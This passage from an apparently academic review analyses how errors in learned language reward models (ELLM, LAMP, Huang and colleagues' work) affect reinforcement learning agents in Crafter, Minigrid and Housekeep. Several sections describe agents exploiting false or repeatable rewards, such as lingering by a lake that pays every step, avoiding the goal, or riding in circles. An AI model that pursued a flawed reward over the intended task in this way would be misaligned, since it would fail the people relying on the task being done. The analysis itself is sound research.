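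The tests differ in how well they show false positives that would occur in practice. The truncated trajectory is the most convincing, because agents often do the first part of a task and fail to finish. Swapped order is also realistic wherever one step depends on another. Reversed video is less realistic. A reversed video of a tree being chopped shows wood leaving the agent's inventory and a result that no player could produce, so a model may never have had a reason to learn about it. But for an instruction like "climb down the ladder", the reversed video shows a mistake an agent could make.

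The negation test is clear evidence that the models don't capture the meaning of the whole sentence, but few goals in these games are instructions to avoid something. Huang and colleagues connect the failure on negation to a wider weakness in how the language models of the time handled it. The truncated instruction is the weakest test, because an agent that chops a tree and then drinks water has still chopped a tree, so a high score for "chop a tree" is reasonable.

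### When goals are rare, most rewards can be false

A confusion matrix shows how likely a reward is, given what the agent did. For training, the probability that a rewarded agent actually reached the goal matters more, and it depends on how often the agent reaches the goal overall.

Let p be the share of transitions that reach the goal, r the recall (the share of those that the reward model detects) and f the false positive rate on all the other transitions. The share of rewards that the agent deserves, called the precision, is

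precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

The table illustrates what happens over 100,000 transitions as the goal gets rarer. Every row uses the same reward model, with a recall of 89%, which corresponds to ELLM's average false negative rate of 11%, and an invented false positive rate of 2%.

| Goal reached in | Deserved rewards | False positive rewards | Share deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 transitions | 44,500 | 1,000 | 98% |
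| 1 of 20 | 4,450 | 1,900 | 70% |
| 1 of 100 | 890 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 1 of 1,000 | 89 | 1,998 | 4% |

In the last row, the reward model still rewards 89 of the 100 successes and correctly withholds reward from 98% of the other 99,900 transitions. The remaining 2% is roughly 2,000 false positives, far more than the 89 correct rewards.

When a goal is this rare, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.09%, or about one in 1,100, for at least half of the rewards to be correct. Tests the size of Du and colleagues' can't confirm a rate this low, since even 100 examples without an error only rule out rates above about 3%.

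The table also shows how much ELLM gained by running its learned captioner only on successful actions. If 19 of every 20 actions fail, excluding them makes each goal 20 times as common among the remaining transitions.

ELLM rewards each goal only once per episode, which reduces the number of false rewards but doesn't make the remaining rewards more reliable. With the numbers in the last row, and if errors are random, a false match occurs about once every 50 steps and a correct one about once every 1,100. The first match, the only one rewarded, is therefore false about 96% of the time.

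### More goals mean more chances for a false match

The calculation so far considered a single goal. An agent with several goals can get a false reward for any of them. Suppose it has five, reaches none of them on a given step, and has a 5% chance of a false match with each. If the matches are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

so the agent receives a false reward on 23% of such steps. With two goals, as in HomeGrid, it would be just under 10%. These figures are again illustrations.

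In practice, false matches are unlikely to be independent. A caption about collecting something may resemble both "collect wood" and "collect stone". If the five false matches always occurred together, the agent would get a false reward on only 5% of steps, compared with 25% if they never overlapped. Shared words make false matches more common but also bunch them together, which helps a method like ELLM that rewards only the best match. Bunching doesn't help DLLM in the same way, because DLLM adds up the rewards for all matching goals and the average number of false matches per step is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 whether or not they overlap.

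### Why a good test score can mislead

Huang and colleagues tested their reward models on recorded examples before using them to train agents. For Crafter and Minigrid, they collected about 80,000 pairs of trajectories and instructions, labeled using each game's internal state. The expert trajectories came from trained agents in Crafter and a planning program in Minigrid. For Montezuma's Revenge, they wrote about 300 pairs by hand.

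They tested three models: their single-frame model, which is based on PixL2R, and two versions of ELLM-, one built with CLIP and the other with X-CLIP, a similar model pretrained on video. The table gives each model's precision.

| Reward model | Crafter | Minigrid | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLM- with CLIP | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| PixL2R with CLIP | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| ELLM- with X-CLIP | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

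Recall was between 0.95 and 0.98 for all nine, largely because the researchers chose each threshold so that at least 90% of true matches should pass it. A model with poor embeddings can meet that target by accepting almost anything. In Crafter, the X-CLIP model found 97% of the true matches, similar to the CLIP models, but about four in five of the pairs it accepted were wrong.

Even the precision of 0.98 should be treated with some caution. For ELLM- with CLIP in Crafter, a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97 should give an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of about 0.98, but Huang and colleagues list 0.85. Perhaps they calculated each measure separately for every instruction and then averaged the results, which can produce such a gap. If the recall and F1 score instead describe the whole test set, the precision must have been about 0.76.

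Suppose the precision of 0.98 is right and half of the test pairs were true matches. The false positive rate is then about 1.5%. If an agent reaches the goal in 1 of 1,000 transitions, the formula above gives a precision of 6%. So a model with 98% precision on a balanced test could give mostly false rewards to an agent early in training, even if its error rates stay the same.

The reward model's precision would probably be lower during training, because an agent that is still learning doesn't behave like an expert. It stops one cell short of a tree, faces the wrong way, or tries to make a pickaxe without wood. These near misses look a lot like success, and expert recordings contain few of them. Huang and colleagues warn that, for this reason, the high precision on their test set doesn't carry over to training, where the agent ends up in situations unlike those in the data and false positives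 become common.

The situations that the reward model scores also change as the agent learns. Suppose a reward model wrongly detects "drink water" whenever the agent stands facing a lake. The expert drinks as soon as it arrives, so only 1 in 1,000 of the non-matching test examples shows an agent standing there without drinking. On the test, this mistake adds 0.1 percentage points to the false positive rate. If a learning agent later spends a fifth of its time beside the lake without drinking, the same mistake gives a false positive rate of at least 20%. Since training makes rewarded behavior more likely, the mistake itself may well lead the agent to spend more time there. Huang and colleagues describe this feedback in their theoretical analysis. States with undeservedly high scores can draw the agent off the expert's path, and once off it, the agent meets more such states.

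They also looked for false positives during training. In games where the camera moves with the agent, they counted the steps between each reward and the moment the agent reached the goal. A reward that came before the goal counted as a false positive, and a reached goal that the model did not reward counted as a false negative. This count treats a reward that comes one step early the same as one that comes a hundred steps early, although the first is much less serious. Both kinds of error occurred, and Minigrid had many false negatives as well. The researchers attributed these to Minigrid's abstract shapes, which are unlike the pictures the models were pretrained on. Their broader claim that false positives are more common therefore has weaker support in Minigrid than in the other games.

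## When do false positives change what an agent learns?

Most of an agent's rewards can be false without changing which policy is best. False rewards can change the best policy if the agent can get more of them by behaving differently, for example by going to the places where they occur or repeating the actions that trigger them. If the errors are equally likely in every situation, the agent can't do this, and they mostly slow learning down.

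### Errors at the same rate everywhere

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, studied errors that depend only on the true reward. Suppose the true reward r is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Let e₋ be the chance that a 0 turns into a 1 (the false positive rate) and e₊ the chance that a 1 turns into a 0 (the false negative rate). Then

expected reward = e₋ + (1 − e₊ − e₋) r

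With a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 11%, the expected reward per step is 0.02 + 0.87r, where r is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Every step yields 0.02 on average whatever the agent does, and a success adds 0.87. Over an episode of 1,000 steps without discounting, an agent that reaches the goal three times can expect a total of 22.61, and an agent that reaches it once can expect 20.87. About 20 of each total comes from false positives, but the better agent still has the higher expected total.

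The same algebra works for any two policies, as long as all episodes have the same length and e₊ + e₋ is below 1. If the sum is exactly 1, success and failure receive the same reward on average, and if it is above 1, failure receives more.

The errors still slow learning. In the example, the number of false rewards typically varies by four or five from one episode to the next, while the two agents' expected totals differ by only 1.74. A learner would have to average over dozens of episodes to tell which policy is better. Wang and colleagues derived an upper limit on the experience an agent needs when it learns from a corrected version of the noisy reward. The limit is proportional to 1/(1 − e₊ − e₋)², which is 1.3 for these error rates and 100 if both rates are 45%.

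*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) notes that when rewards have more than two levels, errors can change the best policy even if they depend only on the true reward. Suppose a reward model should give 0.5 for half a task and 1 for all of it, but usually swaps the two. The agent then gets the most reward by stopping halfway.

### Episodes that can end early

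The constant e₋ adds to the expected reward at every step, so an agent can collect more of it by making the episode longer. Suppose the goal is 50 steps away, reaching it ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.99. With the same error rates, an agent that walks straight to the goal expects 0.79 from false rewards on the way and 0.54 from reaching the goal, for a total of 1.33. An agent that never reaches the goal expects 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2. The best policy under this reward is therefore to avoid the goal, even though the false positive rate is only 2% and is the same everywhere.

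Wang and colleagues tested a case where the constant was negative. In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a cart and earns +1 for every step until the pole falls or 200 steps have passed. The researchers randomly flipped some of these rewards to −1. With 10% flipped, the average reward per step was 0.8, and DQN, a standard learning algorithm, kept the pole up for 187.2 steps on average. With 70% flipped, the average reward was −0.4, so each additional step lowered the agent's total reward on average, and DQN kept the pole up for only 17.2 steps.

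The error rates in that run added up to 0.7, so the condition on e₊ + e₋ held. The problem arose because rewards were negative on average and the agent could end the episode early. If the errors had turned +1 into 0 instead of −1, the average reward would have been 0.3, and keeping the pole up would still have been the best policy.

Wang and colleagues also trained DQN on a corrected reward, which multiplies each unflipped +1 by 5.67 to bring the average back to 1. DQN scored 185.8 with this reward. The corrected rewards fluctuate even more than the flipped ones, so the low score on the flipped rewards must have come mainly from the shifted average rather than the randomness.

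### Errors tied to particular situations

Learned reward models make more errors in some situations than in others. ELLM's captions matched "chop grass" when the agent chopped a tree, and a model might wrongly detect drinking whenever the agent faces a lake. An agent can affect how often it gets false rewards like these.

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 is standing by a lake that triggers a false reward of 0.1. The true goal is 50 steps away and gives a reward of 1.

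| What the agent does | Reward | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal | 1, once | 0.61 |
| Stays by the lake, which pays every step | 0.1 per step, false | 10 |
| Stays by the lake, which pays only once | 0.1 in total, false | 0.1 |

If the lake gives a false reward at every step, staying there is worth about 16 times as much as the goal. Even a false reward of 0.01 per step would be worth 1, which is more than the goal's 0.61. The best policy under the learned reward is then to stay at the lake forever. We can call this harm a changed optimum, because the learned reward and the true reward have different best policies.

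If the agent can collect the lake's reward only once per episode, the best policy still goes to the goal, with at most a short detour to pick up the extra 0.1. But an agent that is still learning hasn't found the goal yet. Suppose that by acting randomly it gets the lake's reward in one episode out of 10 and reaches the goal in one out of 10,000. It will receive about 1,000 false rewards before the first true one, and each of them makes it more likely to go to the lake. If the goal is in the other direction, the agent becomes less likely to find it than when it started, a harm that can be called misdirected search.

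When false positives misdirect an agent's search but leave the optimal policy unchanged, more training can overcome the problem if the agent keeps exploring. More training doesn't help when false positives change the optimal policy, because the agent only gets better at the wrong behavior.

False rewards can change the optimal policy even if the agent can collect each one only once. If hundreds of states each give a one-time reward of 0.1, an agent that visits them one after another collects almost 0.1 per step. This affects how to interpret Huang and colleagues' simulated comparison of the two kinds of error, in which the false positives were one-time rewards of 0.1 in a share of irrelevant states. A single false reward can also change the optimal policy if it is large enough and collecting it ends the episode, for example because the agent has to jump off a cliff to get it.

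Capping the total reward for each instruction also gives partial protection. In the older designs that Huang and colleagues tested, the cap was 2.0, so an agent that stayed by the lake would get at most 2 instead of 10. But once the total reached the cap, the reward model moved on to the next instruction as if the agent had completed the current one, so the agent got no reward if it then carried out the earlier instruction.

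### Added rewards that cancel out

Researchers met this kind of loop long before they used learned language rewards. In a well-known example from 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress toward a goal, and learned to ride in circles and collect the reward again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several known failures of reward shaping to the form of the added reward and proved that another form is safe. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

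F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task's own reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Goyal and colleagues' hints in Montezuma's Revenge had this form.

Suppose the lake has a potential of 0.1 and everywhere else has 0. The agent receives 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 for arriving at the lake, −0.001 for each further step there, and −0.1 for leaving. If it leaves on the step after it arrives, its total discounted reward is 0.099 − 0.99 × 0.1 = 0. If it stays forever, the penalties add up to 0.099 after discounting, so the total is also 0. When the lake gave a reward of 0.1 per step, staying forever was worth 10.

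Over a long episode, the added rewards always sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy gets the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change except rescaling the whole reward can make a worse policy optimal.

A raw similarity score is not guaranteed to preserve the task reward's ranking of policies, because the agent is rewarded for a high score and that reward is never subtracted later. Converting the score into a potential would preserve the ranking, but this would not help in pretraining, where there is no task reward. Every policy would get the same total, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one over another.

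The guarantee also covers only the optimal policy. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves, for several learning algorithms, that potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing an agent's initial estimates of its actions' values. If the lake's potential is too high, the agent starts out overestimating the value of going there. Experience will eventually correct the estimate, but until then it misdirects the agent's search.

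Even a sensible potential may slow learning. In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) added potential-based rewards to a standard algorithm in simulated robot tasks, and the algorithm did worse than with the original reward. They think one reason is that the added rewards changed the scale of the values the algorithm had to learn.

### The argument from heuristic-guided learning

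Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives, basing this on a theorem by Cheng and colleagues. The theorem concerns agents that have a heuristic h(s), a guess at the best return achievable from state s. The true best return is V*(s), which is 0.61 in the example above because the goal gives a reward of 1 and is 50 steps away.

With a good guess, an agent can look a few steps ahead and rely on the guess for the rest, much as a chess player calculates a few moves and then judges the position. Cheng and colleagues implement this by changing both the reward and the discount factor:

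r̃ = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

γ̃ = λγ

With λ = 1, the agent faces the original problem. A smaller λ makes the agent rely more on the guess and less on distant rewards.

For any policy π, the theorem then says that

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = regret + bias

The left side is the optimality gap, the return the agent loses by following π instead of the best policy. Regret is the part it loses because it hasn't fully solved the altered problem, and bias is the part due to the altered problem differing from the original one.

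Cheng and colleagues also proved that the bias is at most

(1 − λ)γ × (U + O)

U adds up V* − h along the best policy's path, so it grows if the guess h is too low there. O adds up h − Ṽ* along the learner's path, so it grows if h is too high there. Ṽ* is the best achievable value in the altered problem. Later steps count for less in both sums.

The second sum disappears from the bound if the heuristic is pessimistic. Formally, every state must have some action for which the reward plus γ times the heuristic's guess for the next state is at least its guess for the current state. Cheng and colleagues call such a heuristic improvable and prove that it never exceeds Ṽ*. O is then zero or negative, so only U limits the bias.

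Huang and colleagues apply this to instructions by treating the learned reward as a heuristic. A high reward for an instruction suggests that the agent has completed a necessary step and is closer to the final goal. Suppose the reward model wrongly detects that the agent has picked up a key. The agent then seems to be 10 steps from the goal, so the guess is 0.90. It is really 50 steps away, and even the best next state is worth only 0.61. If the guesses for the next states are accurate, they are all at most 0.61, which is lower than the current guess of 0.90, so the heuristic isn't pessimistic.

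A single false positive is therefore enough to make the heuristic no longer pessimistic. A false negative lowers the heuristic's guess, so according to Huang and colleagues, the heuristic stays pessimistic and the bound still holds. They conclude that false positives increase the bias "without an upper bound" and therefore slow learning more than false negatives do.

### Where the argument holds and where it fails

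The claim that the bias is unlimited is wrong, because regret can't be negative and so the bias can't exceed the optimality gap. If rewards are never negative, that gap can't exceed V*(s₀), because the worst an agent can do is earn nothing. In the example, the agent can lose at most 0.61, however bad the guesses are. In their appendix, Huang and colleagues report only that they found no closed-form bound for overestimates.

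Cheng and colleagues give a closed-form bound on the bias that covers both overestimates and underestimates. If the guess is within ε of V* in every state, the bias is at most ε(1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)², or about 35ε when γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. A maximum error of 0.1 then gives a bound of 3.5, far more than the 0.61 that the agent could lose, so the bound doesn't help much in practice.

Overestimates aren't necessarily harmful, either. Adding 5 to a perfect guess in every state makes every state a false positive under Huang and colleagues' definition. But by Cheng and colleagues' theorem, adding a constant changes neither regret nor bias, because only the differences between states matter. This resembles the case of uniform errors, where every policy collected the same extra amount.

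False negatives are also less safe than the argument suggests. A false negative on the best policy's path increases U, which weakens the bound even if the heuristic stays pessimistic. It can also break the formal condition for pessimism. Suppose the guess for the current state is correct at 0.61, but a false negative lowers the guess for the best next state to 0. If no other action does better, the condition fails, although no guess is too high. Huang and colleagues describe the condition as essentially meaning that the heuristic never overestimates, but it requires more than that.

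A toy problem from Cheng and colleagues shows that underestimates can do damage. An agent in a corridor of ten cells had to accept a penalty to reach the best return, while a small reward lay close by in the other direction. The researchers used the returns of a shortsighted policy as the heuristic. These can't be higher than the best achievable returns, and they satisfy the formal condition for pessimism. With λ = 0.5, the agent still learned the wrong policy.

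The theorem also doesn't directly describe what happens with a learned reward, because Cheng and colleagues lower the discount factor when they add the heuristic, while the training procedure that Huang and colleagues describe keeps it at its full value. Suppose the agent is next to a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the heuristic correctly values its current state at 1, and λ = 0.5. Standing still gives a reward of 0.5 × 0.99 × 1 = 0.495 per step. With the lowered discount factor of 0.495, the total discounted reward for standing still forever is 0.98, so finishing is better. With the full discount factor of 0.99, the total is 49.5. Even a perfect heuristic would then give the agent a strong reason not to finish, unless a cap limited the total. The real damage could therefore be larger than the theorem suggests.

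False positives are still the more likely source of trouble. The bound counts underestimates only along the best policy's path, which stays the same throughout training, but it counts overestimates wherever the learner goes, and the learner is drawn to them because it is trained to seek high reward. In a large environment, most states are far from the best path, where an underestimate does little harm but an overestimate can do a lot. Not every false positive is worse than every false negative, however, and one close to the goal can even help by bringing the agent nearer.

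### When a missing reward does more harm

An agent often returns to a place that gives it false rewards. If it also receives a true reward, it may learn that something else gives more reward. After a false negative, the agent has no reason to return, so the error can go uncorrected.

Suppose the language model in ELLM never suggests making a wood pickaxe. The effect is the same as if the reward model never detected one, although this isn't strictly a false negative because the agent has no such goal. The agent gets no reward for making a pickaxe, so it doesn't get better at it. Stone, iron and diamonds all depend on having made one, and random play almost never produces one, so the agent could never receive the rewards for them even if those rewards were perfectly accurate. A reward for stone could teach the agent to make pickaxes, but only after it had made one by chance and used it to mine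 stone.

How the errors are distributed also matters. If the reward model misses a random 11% of pickaxes, the agent still gets a reward for 89 out of 100 and learns almost as well. If the model misses every pickaxe but nothing else, its average error rate is still low, but the agent may be unable to reach much of the game. ELLM's captioner always made this kind of error on "chop grass", so an agent could earn a reward for that event only if the language model worded the goal differently.

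Huang and colleagues compare training without rewards to a random walk, in which the expected time grows with the square of the distance. This model lets us estimate how much missing rewards slow learning. If a task consists of ten equal stages and the agent gets a reward after each, it needs 10 × 1² = 10 units of time. With a reward only at the end, it needs 10² = 100. The next table shows what happens when the reward model permanently misses some of the intermediate rewards.

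| Missing intermediate rewards | Time needed |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| One | 12 |
| Four, none of them next to each other | 18 |
| Four in a row | 30 |
| All nine | 100 |

One missing reward does little harm because the agent only has to cross two stages at once. Four missing rewards in a row do much more harm than four scattered ones. The model is crude, since real training isn't a random walk and some stages, such as the pickaxe, are far harder to cross by chance than others.

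An exploration bonus can make up for some missing rewards by encouraging the agent to try things that the reward model fails to reward. It helps less against a false reward that the agent can collect forever, because the bonus shrinks as places become familiar and the false reward doesn't. Huang and colleagues used such a bonus in some of their simulations, which may partly explain why false positives did more damage there than missing rewards.

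## Does pretraining with a learned captioner still help, during pretraining and on later tasks?

When Du and colleagues replaced ELLM's hard-coded transition captioner with a learned one, the agent explored less well during pretraining but still learned a good deal. However, they ran the learned captioner only on successful actions, which excluded many of the false positives that could do the most harm. They also do not report testing whether an agent pretrained with the learned captioner does better on later tasks.

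### Pretraining with the hard-coded captioner

Du and colleagues measured exploration in Crafter by counting how many different achievements the agent unlocked per episode. The count comes from the game's true state, so it doesn't depend on what the agent earned rewards for. ELLM unlocked about 6 achievements per episode, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds. An agent the researchers call the oracle unlocked about 9.

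The oracle earned a reward for every goal that made sense and was possible in its current situation, while ELLM earned rewards only for goals that the language model suggested. Both used hard-coded detection and rewarded each goal once per episode, so the gap of about three achievements comes mainly from the suggestions. Codex never suggested the wood pickaxe, which was probably the most harmful omission.

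Three methods that reward only novelty stayed below 3 achievements. Two of them were RND and APT, which rewards the agent for situations that look unlike others it has recently met. The third, a baseline called Novelty, worked like the oracle, except that it also rewarded nonsense such as "drink tree" if the agent tried it while facing a tree. Its detection was as good as the oracle's, but the agent unlocked less than a third as many achievements, so accurate detection is not enough if too many of the goals are worthless.

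The ranking of the methods doesn't seem to depend on the researchers' simplifications to the game. When they restored the enemies' original toughness and the original requirements for making a table, the scores changed slightly but the ranking stayed the same.

### Swapping in the learned captioner

Du and colleagues repeated the pretraining with the learned captioner, using three seeds. They report that performance drops, "especially for ELLM", but is still relatively good. Overall, they call ELLM robust to the imperfect captioner. They don't give the size of the drop in their text.

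They found robustness to only one kind of false reward. The simulator screened out failed actions, so every false reward was for a real event under the wrong name, such as a reward for "chop grass" when the agent had chopped a tree.

Such rewards can still teach an agent a lot. Suppose a captioner described every successful action with a randomly chosen phrase. Its confusion matrix would be terrible, but the agent would still get rewards only when its actions worked. It would learn to walk up to a tree before chopping and to face a cow before attacking, but not which of these matched the goal the language model had generated. If the same captioner ran on every step, the agent could get as much reward for standing in a field as for chopping a tree.

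ELLM's rule of rewarding each goal once per episode also limits the damage. If the language model suggests 15 different goals in an episode, the agent can collect at most 15 rewards, whether they are true or false and however long the episode lasts. (This assumes that a false reward uses up its goal. If only a true achievement did, the agent could collect the reward for "chop grass" from one tree after another.)

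Du and colleagues tested removing the once-per-episode rule, but with the hard-coded captioner. The agent fixated on a few easy goals, which shows that repeated rewards cause this problem even when every reward is correct. We do not know how much worse the learned captioner would make it.

Counting achievements also hides some of the harm. An agent that earns the reward for "chop grass" by chopping a tree still collects wood, which raises the count, but the count doesn't measure whether the agent would chop grass when asked. That is a serious omission if the agent should later follow instructions, though it hardly matters if pretraining only has to produce an agent that explores well.

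### Did ELLM do worse than plain reinforcement learning?

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) describe the captioner experiment very differently in *Overcoming Reward Model Noise in Instruction-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. They say Du and colleagues had trouble training an agent with a learned reward model and blamed an average false negative rate of 11%.

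Du and colleagues gave the 11% as evidence that the captioner detects achievements well. They named false positives as its weakness, but didn't describe the training as a failure. The confusion may have started with their warning that false negatives can permanently keep an agent from learning a skill. Their example was the wood pickaxe, which Codex never suggested, and the captioner didn't cause that omission.

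In the later version of their paper, Huang and colleagues claim that without its hard-coded reward model, ELLM's agent did worse than "a pure RL agent without any reward shaping", but they cite no figure or table for this. The claim can't come from the captioner experiment, which took place in pretraining. There is no task reward in pretraining, so an agent with no substitute reward would have had nothing to learn from. Du and colleagues did compare ELLM with agents trained from scratch on later tasks, but they report those results only for the hard-coded captioner.

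The closest support comes from Huang and colleagues' own experiments with ELLM-, which scored 10.8 in Crafter, while an agent trained with PPO on the environment's reward alone scored 16.8. But ELLM- lacked both of ELLM's safeguards, since it also scored failed actions and could reward the same instruction repeatedly.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that ELLM-'s fixed list of steps toward mining a diamond also limited the agent, since it didn't cover situations such as a zombie attack. Some of the gap between 10.8 and 16.8 must therefore be due to these instructions and not to false positives.

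Both findings could easily be true. A noisy reward model may be tolerable when the simulator filters out failed actions and the agent is rewarded only once for each goal, but harmful without either safeguard. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show which safeguard matters more. Neither group's experiments support the claim that ELLM itself performed worse than plain reinforcement learning.

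### Correct rewards for pointless goals

Even with the hard-coded captioner, the agent often earned rewards that were correct but unhelpful, for pointless goals such as "attack plant".

Goals that defy common sense made up 16.4% of the language model's suggestions but 32.4% of the goals that earned a reward, because the environment makes only some kinds of bad suggestions impossible to carry out. An agent can't earn a reward for "drink water" when there is no water nearby, so that suggestion does no harm. But it can attack a plant whenever one is in front of it, and it earns a reward if the language model suggested doing so.

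Du and colleagues also tested how much ELLM depended on the examples in its prompt. Six of the ten different sensible actions that earned the agent rewards appeared in those examples, so some of the common sense came from the researchers. They then wrote a second prompt with only two example goals and more detailed instructions. The table compares the goals under the two prompts.

| Kind of goal | First prompt, suggested | First prompt, rewarded | Second prompt, suggested | Second prompt, rewarded |
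|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Defies common sense | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Doesn't fit the situation | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Impossible in Crafter | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

With the second prompt, more than half of the rewarded goals were pointless, yet the agent did about as well in pretraining as before. An agent can apparently tolerate many useless rewards as long as useful ones are also available and no reward repeats within an episode. The Novelty baseline shows that this tolerance has a limit. It rewarded every nonsensical combination of a verb and an object, which probably gave the agent far more distractions than the language model's short lists did.

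In this setting, a false positive can be more useful than a correct reward. An agent rewarded for "chop grass" after chopping a tree has wood and can go on to build a table, while one correctly rewarded for "attack plant" has made no progress toward another goal. The share of false rewards is therefore a poor guide to how much pretraining will suffer, because the effect also depends on what the agent was doing when it got them.

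### Seven later tasks in Crafter

Du and colleagues tested whether pretraining helped on seven later tasks, for which the agent received a true reward.

| Task | What the agent has to do | What pretraining could have taught it |
|---|---|---|
| Place crafting table | Chop a tree and build a table | Most agents have done this |
| Attack cow | Chase a cow and attack it | Most agents have done this |
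| Make wood sword | Build a table, chop another tree and make the sword | Possible, but many agents rarely or never did it |
| Mine stone | Build a table, make a wood pickaxe, find stone and mine it | Mostly only the first steps |
| Deforestation | Chop four trees in a row | Chopping one tree, but not repeating it |
| Gardening | Collect water, then chop grass | Perhaps both steps, but not in sequence |
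| Plant row | Put two plants in a row | Planting, but the state captioner has no word for a row |

Mining stone was so hard that every pretraining method failed when the only reward came at the end. The researchers therefore added a reward for each step along the way.

Fine-tuning a pretrained agent means continuing to train the same network on the new reward. In Crafter, this worked badly for every method, including the oracle. Early in fine-tuning, agents often lost all the useful behavior they had learned, even walking around and interacting with objects.

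Du and colleagues think the cause was a mismatch between the amounts of reward in pretraining and in the later task. Their learning algorithm, DQN, estimates how much future reward each action will bring and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. In an invented example, the estimates after pretraining are 3.0 for chopping a tree, 2.8 for walking and 1.0 for doing nothing, and the new task rewards only attacking a cow. The agent chops and walks as before, gets no reward, and lowers both estimates. Once both fall below the estimate for doing nothing, which it has had less occasion to correct, the agent usually stands still and is unlikely to find a cow.

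The researchers tried a lower learning rate, freezing the early layers of the network, rescaling the rewards and exploring less at the start. Each of these helped somewhat, but the agents then learned more slowly or ended up worse than agents trained from scratch. The oracle had the same trouble, so false positives can't be the main cause, but they could make it worse by adding to the rewards the agent learns to expect.

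The second method, guided exploration, worked better. It trains a new agent from scratch on the task's true reward. Like any DQN agent, the new one takes some random actions to explore, but guided exploration replaces half of these with actions from the pretrained policy, which is kept fixed. If the agent is in front of a tree, a random pick from 260 actions will almost never be "chop tree", but the pretrained policy may well choose it.

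The pretrained policy has less influence as training goes on. In Crafter, the share of random actions eventually drops to 1%, and the pretrained policy then picks only about one action in 200. The new agent learns its estimates of future reward entirely from the true reward. A false positive in pretraining can therefore misdirect the new agent's search, but it can't change which policy is best for the later task.

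### What the results on later tasks show

With guided exploration, ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks. Du and colleagues compared it mainly with RND and APT, the strongest of the other methods, using five seeds per task. Results varied a lot between tasks and between seeds. ELLM agents usually learned to place tables and attack cows during pretraining, so they did reliably well on those tasks. They usually hadn't learned to make a wood sword, and success on that task depended on how soon an agent happened to make one.

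The version of ELLM whose policy also takes goals as input did best on average, but the researchers gave it the sequence of subgoals for each task, such as chopping a tree before building a table. RND and APT cannot use such a list, so some of the advantage may come from the extra instructions. The version without goals also had some success on every task without this help, which is better evidence that the pretraining itself was useful.

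None of these results involved the learned captioner. Du and colleagues report how it affects pretraining in Crafter, but not how it affects performance on later tasks, so it is still unknown whether its false positives affect that performance.

Whether pretraining still helps may depend on whether the policy takes goals as input. An agent that doesn't would probably still be a useful guide, because it would know how to chop trees and attack cows whatever the captioner called them. An agent that does has to learn what the words mean, and it learns the wrong meaning from a wrong caption. If it has learned from the captioner's errors that "chop grass" means chopping a tree, it may collect the water in the gardening task and then look for a tree.

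### When the language model picks the wrong goals

In Du and colleagues' Housekeep experiments, detection was accurate but the list of goals wasn't. Each of the four scenes had one room and five misplaced objects. The agent could use only basic actions, such as turning, stepping forward, and picking up and placing objects. A hard-coded captioner read the objects' positions from the simulator.

The researchers compared the language model's yes-or-no answers about each placement with Housekeep's answer key, which came from a survey of people.

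| | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct placements accepted | 85.7% | 87.5% | 50% | 66.7% |
| Wrong placements rejected | 93.8% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 87.6% |

In three of the four scenes, ELLM put more objects in the right place during pretraining than the other methods did. It did much better in the first two scenes than in the last two. Du and colleagues attribute this to the language model's more accurate judgments in the first two.

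The language model, however, wrongly accepted 6% of the bad placements in both scene 1 and scene 3, while it missed 14% of the good ones in scene 1 and half in scene 3. Missed good placements could therefore explain why pretraining went worse in scene 3, but wrong acceptances can't. For an agent trying to tidy the room, missing a good placement has the same effect as a false negative. This is evidence against treating false positives as the greater danger in every setting.

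This evidence is weak, though, because the scenes also differed in their objects and layout, and the percentages probably rest on very few placements (six out of seven would give 85.7%). Even a low rate of wrong acceptances can produce many wrong goals, since most possible placements are wrong.

Fine-tuning worked better in Housekeep than in Crafter. After four million steps of pretraining, the agents trained for another million on the answer key's reward. ELLM matched or beat the other methods. Its rewards before and after the switch were similar, so the agent had less to unlearn. The version of ELLM that takes goals as input got worse when fine-tuning began. The researchers suspect this was because it reads all its goals as one piece of text, so changing one goal changes the whole input. RND and APT, whose pretraining rewards had little to do with tidying, did comparatively better with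 guided exploration.

### LAMP: using a noisy reward only for pretraining

ELLM's learned captioner got help from the simulator, whereas LAMP (Language Reward Modulated Pretraining) computes its language reward directly from camera images. In *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023) assume that such rewards are too unreliable to teach a task but may be good enough to make an agent explore sensibly.

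The researchers took recordings of an expert robot arm carrying out tasks and scored each frame with three models that compare images with language. A good reward should rise as the arm gets closer to finishing, but the scores jumped around, so they concluded that training directly on these rewards was unlikely to work.

LAMP takes its reward from R3M, a model trained on first-person videos of people doing everyday things. Given the first image of an episode, the current image and an instruction, R3M scores how well the instruction explains the change between the two images. LAMP applies no similarity threshold to this score, so the agent can receive some reward for almost anything that looks vaguely like progress.

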